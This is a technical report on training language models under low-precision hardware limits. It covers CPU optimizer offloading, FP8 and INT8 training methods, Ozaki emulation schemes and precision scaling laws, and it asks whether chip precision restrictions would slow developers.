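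Developers can also run the optimizer on the host CPU, the ordinary processor that controls a server's AI chips. They usually do this to save GPU memory. The GPU sends the gradients to the CPU, which stores the master weights and optimizer states, updates the weights and returns a 16-bit copy.

Early systems slowed training because the GPU and CPU spent much of their time waiting for each other. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) reports that the CPU's arithmetic was not the bottleneck. Letting the GPU begin the next step before the CPU had finished the update increased throughput by a factor of 1.12 to 1.59. The GPU then used weights that were one update old, but this did not harm the final model if the overlap began after the earliest part of training.

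Moving data between the two processors can take longer than the arithmetic. *Practical offloading for fine-tuning LLM on commodity GPU via learned sparse projectors* (2024) reports slowdowns of 1.93 to 4.28 times with the same approach on a laptop GPU and a workstation GPU. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the laptop, the GPU's computation took less than half as long as the data transfers it had to wait for.

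Lian and colleagues tested a faster machine, NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU and a Grace CPU in one package. Their optimizer took 0.082 seconds per billion parameters on the CPU. Most of that time was probably spent moving data through memory. For each parameter, an FP32 update moves 28 bytes, because it reads the gradient and both reads and writes the master weight and two moments. At the CPU's memory speed of 500 GB per second, this takes 0.056 seconds per billion parameters.

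With the older software, the GPU was still idle for 40% to 50% of each step. Lian and colleagues reduced this idle time by starting updates as soon as gradients arrived, before checking the gradients for invalid or overly large values. If a check failed, the CPU undid the update. In a test with a 175-billion-parameter model, this happened in only 0.12% of steps after the first 1,000.

The system trained models up to 67% faster than a GPU that ran the optimizer itself. Much of the gain came from freeing GPU memory, which allowed larger batches without recomputing activations. The comparison used one GPU and small models, so a large cluster, where each GPU stores only part of the optimizer state, would probably gain less.

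The fastest version also left some of the updates on the GPU, but a chip without FP32 units could not perform them. For a 5-billion-parameter model, moving these updates to the CPU as well reduced throughput by about 12%, from 239 trillion to 209 trillion operations per second.

The slowdown should be smaller in a large cluster because many CPUs share the update. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had about 328 million parameters for each GPU in its training run. If each GPU had its own Grace CPU, the update would take about 0.03 seconds. At the run's average speed, a batch of 4 million tokens took about 1.3 seconds, so the update would add 2% to 3% to the training time even if the CPUs and GPUs never worked at the same time. Larger batches would reduce this percentage, but the update would take longer on servers where several GPUs share a CPU over slower links.

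A CPU is much too slow for the attention products and the output layer. These multiplications make up 14% of the example model's arithmetic, and the GH200's CPU has only about 1/330 of the peak arithmetic speed of its Hopper GPU. A developer without 16-bit tensor cores would have to run the multiplications in FP8 or on the GPU's general-purpose cores.

Doing the remaining BF16 matrix multiplications on the general-purpose cores could be slow. Suppose these cores multiply BF16 matrices at a seventh of the tensor cores' speed, as on the H100, and the tensor cores run FP8 twice as fast as BF16. Matrix multiplication in the example model would then take about 2.5 times as long as in a normal FP8 run. In the model four times as wide, it would take about 1.5 times as long.

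Running attention in FP8 would take less compute, and some of the Apertus team have already done this. There is less evidence that FP8 works for the output layer. Using it there widened the loss gap in Lee and colleagues' small GPT-2 model, but their software used one scale for each tensor, and finer scaling might reduce the gap.

### Compressing the optimizer states

Both optimizer moments can be stored in 8 bits with little loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters. COAT, a method by Xi and colleagues, stores them in FP8 with one scale for every 128 values and also compresses many of the activations kept for the backward pass.

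E4M3, an 8-bit format, has enough range for the optimizer's moments but too little precision. Within a group, the largest second moment is usually less than ten times the smallest, while E4M3 covers a ratio of about 229,000, so most of its range goes unused and nearby values round to the same number.

COAT spreads the values out by raising them to a power k before rounding. If the largest value in a group is ten times the smallest, k is about 5.4, because 10^5.4 is close to the ratio between the largest and smallest positive values E4M3 can represent. For example, E4M3 would normally round 1.05 to 1.0. COAT first raises 1.05 to the power 5.4, which gives about 1.30, and this rounds to 1.25. Reversing the power gives 1.04, so the error falls from 5% to less than 1%.

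Xi and colleagues pretrained two OLMo models with COAT:

| Model | Tokens | Training loss, BF16 | Training loss, COAT | Average accuracy, BF16 | Average accuracy, COAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 300 billion | 2.551 | 2.568 | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 250 billion | 2.366 | 2.379 | 73.2% | 72.7% |

The loss rose by 0.7% in the smaller model and 0.5% in the larger one. These figures include the effects of FP8 matrix multiplication and compressed activations, so compressing the optimizer states alone may raise the loss by less. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on four GPUs, COAT reduced the optimizer states from 13.1 to 3.2 GB per GPU and peak memory from 55.1 to 35.6 GB.

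COAT still needs higher-precision arithmetic. At each step, the software converts the optimizer's moments back to a higher-precision format, updates them and compresses them again. A chip with only 8-bit arithmetic could store the compressed moments, but it couldn't update them in the same way.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

Stochastic rounding allows master weights to be stored in 16 bits instead of 32. Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025), in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, pretrained models with up to 6.7 billion parameters using BF16 weights. They report that, compared with FP32 master weights, this gave better validation perplexity, up to 1.54 times the throughput and 30% less memory use. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that stochastic rounding brought the performance of BF16 weights close to that of FP32 weights, even with very small batches.

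Eight-bit weights are much harder to train. The values they can represent are farther apart, so rounding to nearest loses more updates and stochastic rounding adds more noise. *ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models with 30 to 800 million parameters on 100 tokens per parameter. It stored the weights of the blocks' linear layers in FP8 and compared several ways of updating them. The table gives the final validation loss for three of the six model sizes.

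| Method | 30 million | 430 million | 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 with FP32 master weights | 3.324 | 2.646 | 2.531 |
| FP8 with FP32 master weights | 3.325 | 2.649 | 2.534 |
| FP8 only, rounding to nearest | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| FP8 only, stochastic rounding | 3.401 | 2.838 | 2.947 |
| FP8 only, ECO with rounding to nearest | 3.364 | 2.724 | 2.605 |
| FP8 only, ECO with stochastic rounding | 3.332 | 2.654 | 2.540 |

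Without master weights, rounding to nearest failed at all six model sizes. Stochastic rounding avoided divergence, but its loss was 2% higher than BF16's in the smallest model and 16% higher in the largest. The 800-million-parameter model ended with a higher loss than the 430-million-parameter one.

ECO recovers most of this difference by putting the rounding error into the optimizer's momentum. After each update, the software rounds the weight to FP8 and calculates how much the rounding changed it. It then adjusts the momentum by

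(1/η) × (1 − 1/β) × e

where e is the weight before rounding minus the weight after rounding, η is the learning rate and β is the share of the momentum that carries over to the next step. With β = 0.9, a lost increase of 0.0001 adds 0.00001 to the next update, 0.000009 to the one after that, and so on, until the additions total 0.0001. If rounding removes part of these updates too, the software feeds that error back in the same way.

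With stochastic rounding, ECO's loss was only 0.24% above BF16's in the smallest model and 0.37% in the largest. The gap grew gradually with model size, but the larger models also trained on more tokens, so either the size or the extra tokens could be the cause. Nikdan and colleagues also pretrained a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 2.1 billion, and again got results close to those with master weights.

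ECO removes the master weights but still needs a higher-precision number for each weight. The momentum stores the digits lost in rounding, and both moments stay in a longer format. Memory for weights and optimizer states falls from 12 to 9 bytes per parameter, and the moments take up 8 of those 9. The experiments also used FP8 only in the forward pass and left the embedding and output layer unquantized.

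Another approach is to change the size of the updates. *M+Adam* (Liang, Loeschcke and colleagues, 2026) combines Adam's usual update, which adds a small amount to the weight, with one that multiplies the weight by a factor close to 1. Multiplication helps move large weights, where the gaps between representable values are wide. Addition moves weights near zero and lets them change sign, which multiplication cannot do.

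Liang and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, storing the weights in BF16, FP8 or NVFP4. They report stable training without stochastic rounding and lower perplexity than standard Adam. The runs with NVFP4 weights used FP8 for matrix multiplication and, unusually, stored the master weights themselves in 4 bits. However, the method needs a third running average for each weight, which offsets some of the memory savings, and they trained the 1-billion-parameter models on only about 20 billion tokens.

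### The strongest remaining obstacle

The hardest part of training to do in low precision is adding many small changes to a larger number. This happens when the master weights are updated and when weight gradients are summed. In experiments by Nikdan and colleagues, 8-bit weights with ordinary rounding failed at every model size, although 8-bit multiplication with FP32 master weights did almost no harm. They also cite FP8-LM, an earlier project in which storing the accumulated updates in FP8 failed for large language models.

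Training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a much larger model, first diverged after NVIDIA switched one of the gradient sums from FP32 to BF16, and NVIDIA had to return it to FP32 to continue.

The experiments with ECO and M+Adam suggest that master weights may eventually become unnecessary. But the largest model pretrained in these experiments had 2.1 billion parameters, and both methods calculate each new weight in a longer format before rounding it. ECO also relies on moments stored in a longer format. COAT shortens the moments but keeps the master weights. None of these experiments trained a model using only short numbers for both storage and arithmetic.

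Developers training in FP4 also keep some linear layers in BF16, which is a further obstacle to training on chips limited to low precision. FP8 runs have less need for such layers. The attention products and output layer account for more arithmetic than the weight updates, but there is less evidence that they need 16 bits.

This obstacle would add little to a precision limit on matrix units alone. The updates take less than a millionth of the arithmetic in the example model, and ordinary CPUs can perform them in FP32. To block them, a rule would have to restrict the chip's general-purpose cores, which inference also uses for steps such as normalization, and stop developers from running the updates on host CPUs instead.

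## Training on chips limited to INT8

Limiting chips to INT8 looks stricter than limiting them to FP8 or FP4, because 8-bit integers have no exponent and gradients span a far wider range than 127 evenly spaced steps can cover. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025), a paper on scientific computing, repeats the common view that INT8 works well for inference but is poorly suited to training.

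Experiments with language models contradict this view, at least for the large matrix multiplications. Google trained a 16-billion-parameter model in INT8, and its final loss was within 0.1% of the loss with BF16. Software can also combine several INT8 multiplications into a more precise one. But no developer appears to have published a large language model pretrained mainly in INT8, so the evidence is weaker than for FP8 or FP4.

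### How a shared scale replaces the exponent

Integer hardware can imitate floating point if software tracks the exponents separately. In block floating point, a group of integers shares one exponent or scale factor. The chip multiplies and adds the integers, and the software applies the scales to the sum.

Suppose a layer multiplies the activations 0.50, −0.30, 0.02 and 0.11 by the weights 0.08, 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01, and adds the four products.

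1. The software divides the activations by 0.50/127, which gives 127, −76, 5 and 28 after rounding.
2. It divides the weights by 0.08/127, which gives 127, 32, −79 and 16.
3. The chip computes 127 × 127 − 76 × 32 − 5 × 79 + 28 × 16 = 13,750.
4. The software multiplies this by both scales, (0.50/127) × (0.08/127), and gets 0.0341, which matches the correct answer to three digits.

The next block has its own scales. DeepSeek's FP8 method uses the same arrangement, with FP8 numbers in place of the integers.

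One advantage of INT8 is that long sums can be exact. The product of two INT8 values is at most about 16,000, so a 32-bit integer register can hold the sum of more than 130,000 products without rounding. Hopper's FP8 units drop low-order digits as the sum grows.

Within a block, INT8 rounds large values more accurately than E4M3 and small values less accurately. The two are about equally accurate for values near one sixteenth of the block's maximum. INT8 rounds values below 1/254 of the maximum to zero, so it keeps more small values than FP4 but far fewer than E4M3.

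INT8 hardware can also reproduce FP4 arithmetic exactly, because doubling the FP4 magnitudes gives small integers (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12). *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) uses this to serve models with MXFP4 weights on chips whose fastest matrix units take only INT8, such as Apple's M5.

The method avoids separate scales where possible. MXFP4's scales are powers of two, so the software can fold a block's scale into its integers by doubling them up to three times. Three doublings turn the largest value, 12, into 96, which fits in INT8, but a fourth would give 192, which is too large. A row of weights therefore needs only one scale if its block exponents differ by at most three. In seven models, between 97.9% and 99.97% of rows met this condition, and small adjustments handled the rest.

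*Integer-Exact Microscaling* covers inference only, and gradients probably vary too much for one scale per row. A developer could still multiply FP4 gradients on INT8 units by applying a scale after every block, though this would be slower. An INT8 limit on the matrix units would therefore not rule out NVIDIA's FP4 recipe, though nobody appears to have tried it on such hardware.

### Integer training before large language models

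Research on 8-bit integer training began with image networks. In 2018, Banner and colleagues used 8-bit integers to train convolutional networks, then the standard design for images. Early methods used one scale for each tensor.

Other researchers tried to convert more of the training step. Hao and colleagues list WAGE, which combined 2-bit weights with 8-bit activations and gradients, and WAGEUBN, which also stored optimizer quantities as 8-bit integers. NITI trained image networks using only integer arithmetic.

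Normalization was a recurring difficulty in this work because it relies on averages and divisions, which coarse rounding makes very inaccurate. Some researchers kept it in a format with more bits, and others replaced it with simpler formulas. According to Hao and colleagues, later integer methods mostly protect outliers, small updates and sensitive layers instead of converting everything in the same way.

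Transformers needed finer scaling than image networks. SwitchBack (2023) used a separate scale for each token and each channel of weights, but its experiments were mostly on image models. It used INT8 for the forward pass and the activation gradients and 16 bits for the weight gradients, so two thirds of the matrix multiplication ran in INT8.

A 4-bit integer training method from 2023 used Hadamard transforms to control outliers and kept randomly chosen parts of some matrices in higher precision. In 2024, Jetfire trained GPT-2-style language models with a separate scale for every 32-by-32 block of weights, activations and gradients.

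### Outliers in newer language models

*Accurate INT8 Training Through Dynamic Block-Level Fallback* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that newer language models are harder to train in INT8 than GPT-2. The main reason is the gated linear unit (GLU), a component that multiplies two activations and so produces much larger outliers. The largest activation measured on Wikipedia text was 58 in GPT2-XL, 606 in Llama-3.1-8B and 6,559 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

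With small blocks, an outlier affects only the other values in its block, but those values still round to zero. If a block contains 605, 2.3, 1.0 and −0.4, the scale is 605/127, or about 4.8, so the integers are 127, 0, 0 and 0.

Zhang and colleagues solve this by rounding such a block twice. After the first rounding, the software subtracts the result from the original numbers, which leaves 0, 2.3, 1.0 and −0.4. It then rounds these remainders with a new scale of 2.3/127, which recovers 1.0 as 0.996 and −0.4 as −0.398. The block is now the sum of two INT8 blocks. The chip multiplies each by the same block of weights and adds the results, so it needs no 16-bit matrix units.

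The software uses the second rounding only for activation blocks whose largest value exceeds a threshold. Outliers are sparse in these models, so most blocks need only one rounding. If a fifth of the blocks need a second, the chip does about a fifth more work in the multiplications that involve activations.

Block size affects speed as well as accuracy. The RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, can perform 660 trillion INT8 operations per second, but Zhang and colleagues measured only 270 trillion with Jetfire's 32-by-32 blocks, because the chip spent so much time applying scales. Their own program reached 425 trillion.

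Zhang and colleagues report that their method matched BF16 in fine-tuning and pretraining tests with Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models. Training was up to 1.57 times as fast as in BF16, and the activations stored for the backward pass took 38% less memory. The method still uses FP32 to add up the results of the blocks.

A simpler INT8 method can do noticeably worse. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify news articles and film reviews. Accuracy with simulated INT8 was about two percentage points below FP32 on both tasks (91.4% against 93.5%, and 89.2% against 91.2%), while FP8 matched FP32. They ran each test only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

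### INT8 training at Google

The largest experiments with INT8 training ran on Google's TPU v5e. At launch, AIwire (2023) judged that the chip's performance figures pointed to use in inference rather than training. The v5e could perform 197 trillion operations per second in BF16, fewer than the older TPU v4's 275 trillion, but reached 393 trillion in INT8.

Google nevertheless used the chip for training. AIPressRoom's *Accurate Quantized Training (AQT) for TPU v5e*, a copy of a Google post, describes a software library that converts the matrix multiplications in both the forward and backward passes to INT8. Google trained a 16-billion-parameter language model in INT8 and in BF16, with the same starting weights and data order. The INT8 model's final loss was 0.00133 higher, a difference of less than 0.1%.

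INT8 shortened each training step of this model from 9.1 to 7.3 seconds. It shortened the steps of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 11.8 to 8.4 seconds on MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed. These speedups of about 1.25 and 1.4 times are well below the twofold difference in the chip's rated speeds.

*Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job* (Anantharaman, 2023) describes a test on 50,944 of these chips, which Google believed to be the largest publicly disclosed language-model training job by number of chips. With INT8 training, the cluster reached 5.32 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, it would take about eight days to perform as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining run.

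Google ran this test on models of 16 to 128 billion parameters to measure how well its software scaled, and did not report a finished model. The test shows that INT8 training can run fast on a very large cluster, but it provides no evidence about whether a model would still learn well after trillions of tokens, when several FP8 and FP4 runs developed problems.

In *620 Int8 Training*, a report from the open-source Marin project, Wang, working outside Google, used the same library to train a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on TPU v5e chips. Wang found that the INT8 loss stayed within 1% of the loss in ordinary mixed precision. INT8's speed depended heavily on the settings. Mixed-precision training reached 57% of the chip's rated BF16 speed, while INT8 reached 40% with the default settings and 60% with those from MaxText, Google's open-source training software.

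MaxText's documentation page *Quantization* now recommends a newer library, Qwix, for training in INT8 or FP8. Google Cloud also says that the matrix units of its TPUs can round stochastically in hardware, which helps with training in INT4, INT8 and FP8.

The lack of a public large-scale INT8 training run may reflect developers' choice of hardware more than a technical barrier. Most developers who wanted 8-bit training had NVIDIA chips with FP8, which needs less care with outliers. Google has since moved toward FP8 too. Its *Inside the optimization of FP8 training on Ironwood* describes Ironwood as the first TPU with full native support for FP8 and calls integer formats "legacy".

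### Splitting a number into 8-bit pieces

If some part of training needs more precision than INT8 provides, a chip can compute it from several 8-bit multiplications. The method is the same as long multiplication by hand, with 256 in place of 10. To multiply 300 by 500, we can write each number as a multiple of 256 plus a remainder:

- 300 = 1 × 256 + 44
- 500 = 1 × 256 + 244

The product then takes four small multiplications:

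- 1 × 1 = 1, which counts 65,536 times (256 × 256) and contributes 65,536
- 1 × 244 and 44 × 1, which add up to 288, count 256 times and contribute 73,728
- 44 × 244 = 10,736, which counts once

The total is 65,536 + 73,728 + 10,736 = 150,000.

The piece 244 fits in an unsigned 8-bit number, which can go up to 255, but not in a signed one, which stops at 127. A chip that multiplies only signed 8-bit numbers needs a different split, such as 500 = 2 × 256 − 12, which keeps every piece between −128 and 127. The four products are 1 × 2 = 2, 1 × (−12) = −12, 44 × 2 = 88 and 44 × (−12) = −528. The middle two are both multiplied by 256 and add up to 76, so the total is 2 × 65,536 + 76 × 256 − 528 = 150,000, as before.

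A BF16 significand (the digits of the number without its sign and exponent) is one bit too long for signed INT8. It has 8 bits, 7 stored and one implied, and can be treated as a whole number from 128 to 255. An unsigned 8-bit multiplier can therefore multiply two BF16 significands in one operation, while separate steps handle the signs and exponents. Signed INT8 uses one bit for the sign, which leaves only seven for the significand. Software can either drop the significand's last bit, so that one multiplication is still enough, or split the significand into two pieces.

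In a matrix multiplication, the exponents cause more difficulty than the missing bit. The chip adds up products of numbers with different exponents, so the software first has to put all the numbers in a block on a common scale. This shifts small numbers to the right, and they need extra bits to keep their precision. Storing each number as two signed 8-bit pieces provides those bits. If the block's largest value fills both pieces, any BF16 number at least 1/128 as large keeps all its significant bits, and smaller numbers lose some.

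*Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach multiword arithmetic. The idea dates to at least 1971, when Dekker used pairs of floating-point numbers to get twice the digits. In the 1990s, the team that trained speech models on the T0 chip similarly used two 16-bit words for each number.

### The Ozaki schemes

Scientific computing has a harder version of the same problem. Simulations often need FP64, which has 53 significant bits, but AI chips perform far fewer operations per second in FP64 than at low precision. The Ozaki schemes compute FP64 matrix multiplications on low-precision matrix units. They are the best evidence of what such units can do, because researchers have implemented the schemes and measured their speed and accuracy.

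Ozaki and colleagues proposed the first scheme, Ozaki-I, in 2012. It works in three steps:

1. The software cuts every number in both matrices into slices of a few bits each. The first slices hold the leading digits of all the numbers, the second slices hold the next digits, and so on.
2. The matrix units multiply the slices of one matrix by the slices of the other. Each slice is so short that the accumulator can hold the sum of the products without rounding.
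3. The software multiplies each result by the right power of two and adds them all in high precision.

The number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of slices. Emulating FP64 with E4M3 takes at least 11 slices, and so 11 × 11 = 121 matrix multiplications. Leaving out the products of the least significant slices reduces this to 66, with some loss of accuracy. INT8 slices hold more digits because they have no exponent bits. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library uses seven, which would take 28 multiplications if the least significant products were again left out.

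Ozaki-II, from 2025, uses remainders instead of slices. It relies on the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to reconstruct a whole number from its remainders after division by several numbers that share no common factor. These divisors are called moduli. To multiply 300 by 500 in this way, we can use the moduli 256, 255 and 253 and choose remainders, positive or negative, that fit in signed INT8:

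| Modulus | Remainder of 300 | Remainder of 500 | Product | Remainder of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 44 | −12 | −528 | −16 |
| 255 | 45 | −10 | −450 | 60 |
| 253 | 47 | −6 | −282 | −29 |

The only whole number between about −8.3 million and 8.3 million with the remainders −16, 60 and −29 is 150,000. This calculation took three 8-bit multiplications instead of four. The reduction is much larger for longer numbers, because each additional modulus adds only one multiplication.

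The same method works for entire matrices. The software converts the numbers to large integers and computes their remainders. The chip performs one INT8 matrix multiplication per modulus, and the software reconstructs the results. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) calculates that emulating FP64 takes at least 14 moduli. Every result must be smaller in magnitude than half the product of the moduli, so that no two results have the same remainders. Two 53-bit numbers multiply to at most 2^106, and with the 14 moduli, half the product is more than 2^109.

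Ozaki-II is less efficient with FP8. The FP8 format E4M3 can represent all whole numbers from −16 to 16 but not every whole number beyond that range, so each remainder has to be split into two FP8 numbers. Uchino and colleagues found a way to multiply these pairs with three FP8 multiplications instead of four. They also found a way to use slightly larger moduli, so that 12 are enough. Emulating FP64 multiplication then takes 36 FP8 multiplications, about two and a half times as many as with INT8.

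They measured the speed on NVIDIA's B200 with square matrices of 16,384 rows and columns. (The INT8 results do not carry over to newer chips such as the B300, on which NVIDIA has greatly reduced INT8 speed.)

| Method | Minimum number of 8-bit matrix multiplications for FP64 | Measured FP64-equivalent speed on a B200 (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Ozaki-I with FP8 | 121 | not measured |
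| Ozaki-II with FP8 | 36 | 61 to 65 |
| Ozaki-II with INT8 | 14 | 137 to 138 |

The B200's FP64 units are rated at 37 trillion operations per second, so the INT8 method was more than three times faster than they are. The measured INT8 versions used 15 or 16 moduli, and the FP8 versions used 12 or 13, to come close to the accuracy of cuBLAS's emulation. On the RTX 5080, a gaming GPU with few FP64 units, the INT8 method was 7.4 to 24 times faster than native FP64 for large matrices.

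The schemes work less well on small matrices. When the output matrix was 1,024 by 1,024, both versions of Ozaki-II were slower than the B200's FP64 units. At the largest size, the INT8 version also needs about 27 GB of temporary memory and the FP8 version about 55 GB, although software can reduce this by computing the result in smaller tiles.

### The cost of reaching BF16

Emulating BF16 takes much less computation than emulating FP64, because BF16 has 8 significant bits and FP64 has 53. With each number split into two signed 8-bit pieces, a BF16 matrix multiplication takes four INT8 matrix multiplications. Leaving out the product of the two lower pieces, which contributes least to the result, reduces this to three.

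Ozaki-II offers little advantage for such short numbers. The product of two 8-bit significands is at most 2^16, which requires three moduli. A sum of 4,096 such products can reach 2^28, which requires four. Both approaches therefore need three or four INT8 multiplications, compared with at least 14 for FP64.

On a B200, INT8 runs at twice the rated speed of BF16, so emulated BF16 would take 1.5 to 2 times as long as native BF16 if only the multiplications took time. But the software also has to split the numbers, move the pieces through memory and combine the results. Uchino and colleagues published a formula for the total time, which predicted their measured INT8 speeds to within a few percent. With four moduli and the same large matrices, it gives about 490 trillion operations per second, or about a sixth of the INT8 speed they measured, rather than the quarter that the multiplications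 alone would allow. The formula assumes 64-bit inputs and outputs, so software written for BF16 should lose less time.

A training run would not need this precision everywhere. In the earlier example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters, the attention products and the output layer account for 14% of the arithmetic. If the chip emulated these with four multiplications each and did the rest in plain INT8, matrix multiplication would take about 1.4 times as long as with INT8 alone. It would take about 1.8 times as long if the chip also emulated 16% of the linear layers, the share that NVIDIA kept in BF16 in its 12-billion-parameter FP4 run, and 4 times as long if it emulated every matrix multiplication.

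So far, researchers have demonstrated the Ozaki schemes only on individual matrix multiplications, and nobody appears to have published a full training run that emulates BF16 on INT8 units. It is fairly safe to infer that such a run would work, because training consists largely of matrix multiplications, and how the chip computes them does not matter as long as the results are accurate enough. Zhang and colleagues have already trained language models with some activation blocks split into two INT8 parts, which is a partial version of the same idea.

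The main uncertainty is the range of the numbers. Agullo and colleagues warn that emulated arithmetic can have a narrower range than the native format and may round differently. Gradients far smaller than the largest value in their block would lose digits or become zero, even with two pieces per number. A developer could use smaller blocks or add a third piece, which would increase the number of multiplications from three to six if the software again leaves out the least significant products. Native BF16 doesn't have this problem because every number has its own exponent.

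### Chips without floating-point units

All the recent language-model experiments and speed measurements described here used chips with floating-point units outside the matrix multipliers. Zhang and colleagues add up their block results in FP32, and developers would normally also keep master weights in FP32. A stricter INT8 limit could remove these units too, leaving the chip with only integer arithmetic.

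Software can build floating-point operations from integer ones. Programmable chips generally have 32-bit integer units because they need them to calculate memory addresses. Mukunoki used such units to replace every FP64 instruction in his version of Ozaki-I. To multiply two numbers, his software splits each significand into two 32-bit halves and multiplies each half of one by each half of the other. He left out extreme values for simplicity, but all other results were bit-for-bit identical to those of FP64 hardware. The slowdown was modest because the affected steps spent most of their time waiting for memory.

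Training also needs division, square roots and exponentials, for example in Adam and softmax. Agullo and colleagues describe these operations as an open question for current emulation schemes. Libraries such as MPFR have long computed them using integer arithmetic on ordinary processors, so the difficulty is making them fast. The optimizer could run on the host CPU, but normalization and softmax happen in every layer, so they would have to stay on the chip.

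Normalization and softmax account for about 0.1% of the example model's arithmetic, but the B200's general-purpose units are 60 times slower than its INT8 matrix units, so these steps take about 6% as long as the matrix multiplications. If each floating-point operation took 20 integer operations, a rough estimate is that these steps would take 1.2 times as long as the matrix multiplications and more than double the total time. Simplified formulas like those from early integer training could reduce the added time.

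Block scales would take less computation to apply. If the software restricted them to powers of two, it could apply each one by shifting the bits of an integer sum, without a floating-point operation.

Removing the floating-point units would therefore make training slower, but it would also slow inference, which needs normalization and softmax too.

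## The cost of low precision and the time a limit would buy

Training in a shorter number format takes more operations to reach the same loss because rounding is coarser, but chips also perform more operations per second in that format. If a format needs p times as many operations (its penalty) and runs s times as fast, training takes p/s times as long. With a penalty of 1.5 and a speed gain of 2, a run takes three quarters of the original time, so a rule that forced developers into that format would not slow them down.

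### A predicted floor near 4 bits

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into training it. Most work on precision starts from a law by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022):

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the five constants to experimental results. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

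Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the length of the numbers. They trained 465 small language models in formats of 3 to 16 bits and found that rounding acts as if it removed parameters. A model trained in P bits reaches about the same loss as an unrounded model with

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

parameters, where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because weights, activations and the stored results of attention each contribute one such factor.

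A developer can make up for the loss by training a larger model, which raises the number of operations in proportion. Kumar and colleagues assume that halving the length of the numbers doubles the chip's speed. Chip time is then proportional to P / (1 − e^(−P/γ))³. This is lowest when P/γ ≈ 1.9, the positive solution of e^x = 1 + 3x. They put the best precision at 7 to 8 bits, which implies a γ of about 3.9. The table uses that value to estimate the chip time needed at other lengths.

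| Bits | Operations for the same loss (16 bits = 1) | Chip time (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 1.18 |

Kumar and colleagues warned that developers may have to stop lowering precision at 4 bits, because going below that would require models more than four times larger. Even so, the estimated chip time at 4 bits is slightly less than at 16 bits. A developer with only 4-bit chips would be worse off than one with 8-bit chips, but no worse off than one still training in BF16.

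The law also helps determine whether a limit would hinder larger runs more than smaller ones. If a developer can choose model size, data and precision freely, the best precision does not depend on the amount of computation. If the model size is fixed, the best precision rises with the logarithm of the computation, so models trained on unusually many tokens need higher precision.

The experiments were narrow. Most models had 30 to 220 million parameters, and the largest test model had 1.7 billion. The researchers fitted the law to integer formats and rounded only the forward pass. When they tested it on floating-point formats, the real losses were a little lower than predicted, and the difference was clearer at 4 bits. They present their trends as suggestive and note that changes to a model's design can close much of the gap between low and high precision.

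They also found that when a developer trains a model in BF16 and rounds its weights afterwards, the damage grows with the number of training tokens per parameter. Beyond some point, more training makes the rounded model worse. Models trained in low-precision formats suffer less. A country that kept only 4-bit inference chips might therefore lose some quality in its existing models and would have reason to prefer models trained in 4 bits from the start.

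### A law for floating-point formats

*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), a study led by researchers at Tencent, found that Kumar and colleagues' law fits short floating-point formats poorly. One reason is that it counts only total bits, while exponent and mantissa bits do different things. The Tencent researchers trained 366 models and fitted a law with a separate term for rounding:

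L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E + (D^β / N^α) × K

K = log₂ b / [γ (e + 0.5)^δ (m + 0.5)^ν]

Here e and m are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, b is the number of values that share a scale, and γ, δ and ν are fitted constants. Exponent bits mattered slightly more than mantissa bits, which is consistent with FP4's use of two exponent bits and one mantissa bit.

In this law more data can do harm. The term B / D^β falls as the number of tokens grows, but the rounding term rises. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

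D^(2β) = B × N^α / K

Beyond this critical data size, training on more data raises the loss. If the law holds for the methods developers now use, a developer restricted to FP4 could not always make up for coarse rounding by training for longer. A larger model or smaller blocks would increase the critical size.

The study estimates that the best precision rises with the computing budget but stays between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of budgets. This is less favourable to low-precision formats than Kumar and colleagues' finding that the best precision does not change with the budget, though the estimated range still goes as low as 4 bits.

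Here too, the experiments differ from real FP4 training. The models had 41 to 679 million parameters, apart from two test runs with 1.2 billion. The researchers simulated the formats, rounding to the nearest value. They reduced the precision of only one of the two inputs to each of the three matrix multiplications, choosing the ones where this did the least damage. The law is therefore weak evidence about recipes that reduce the precision of both inputs and use Hadamard transforms and stochastic rounding to limit the harm.

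### Quartet and the case for 4 bits

In *Quartet*, the predecessor of Quartet II, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) argue that FP4 can be the best use of a training budget. Quartet uses MXFP4 for both inputs to all three multiplications in each linear layer, with Hadamard transforms throughout. It sets scales to minimize rounding error in the forward pass and rounds stochastically in the backward pass.

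Their law separates the two passes:

L = (A / (N × eff_N)^α + B / (D × eff_D)^β)^γ + E

Rounding in the forward pass makes a model perform as if it had fewer parameters (N), and eff_N is the effective share of its actual parameters. Rounding in the backward pass makes it perform as if it had trained on fewer tokens (D), and eff_D is the effective share of the actual tokens. Both shares are 1 when rounding does no harm. Since training operations are proportional to N × D, the penalty is 1 / (eff_N × eff_D).

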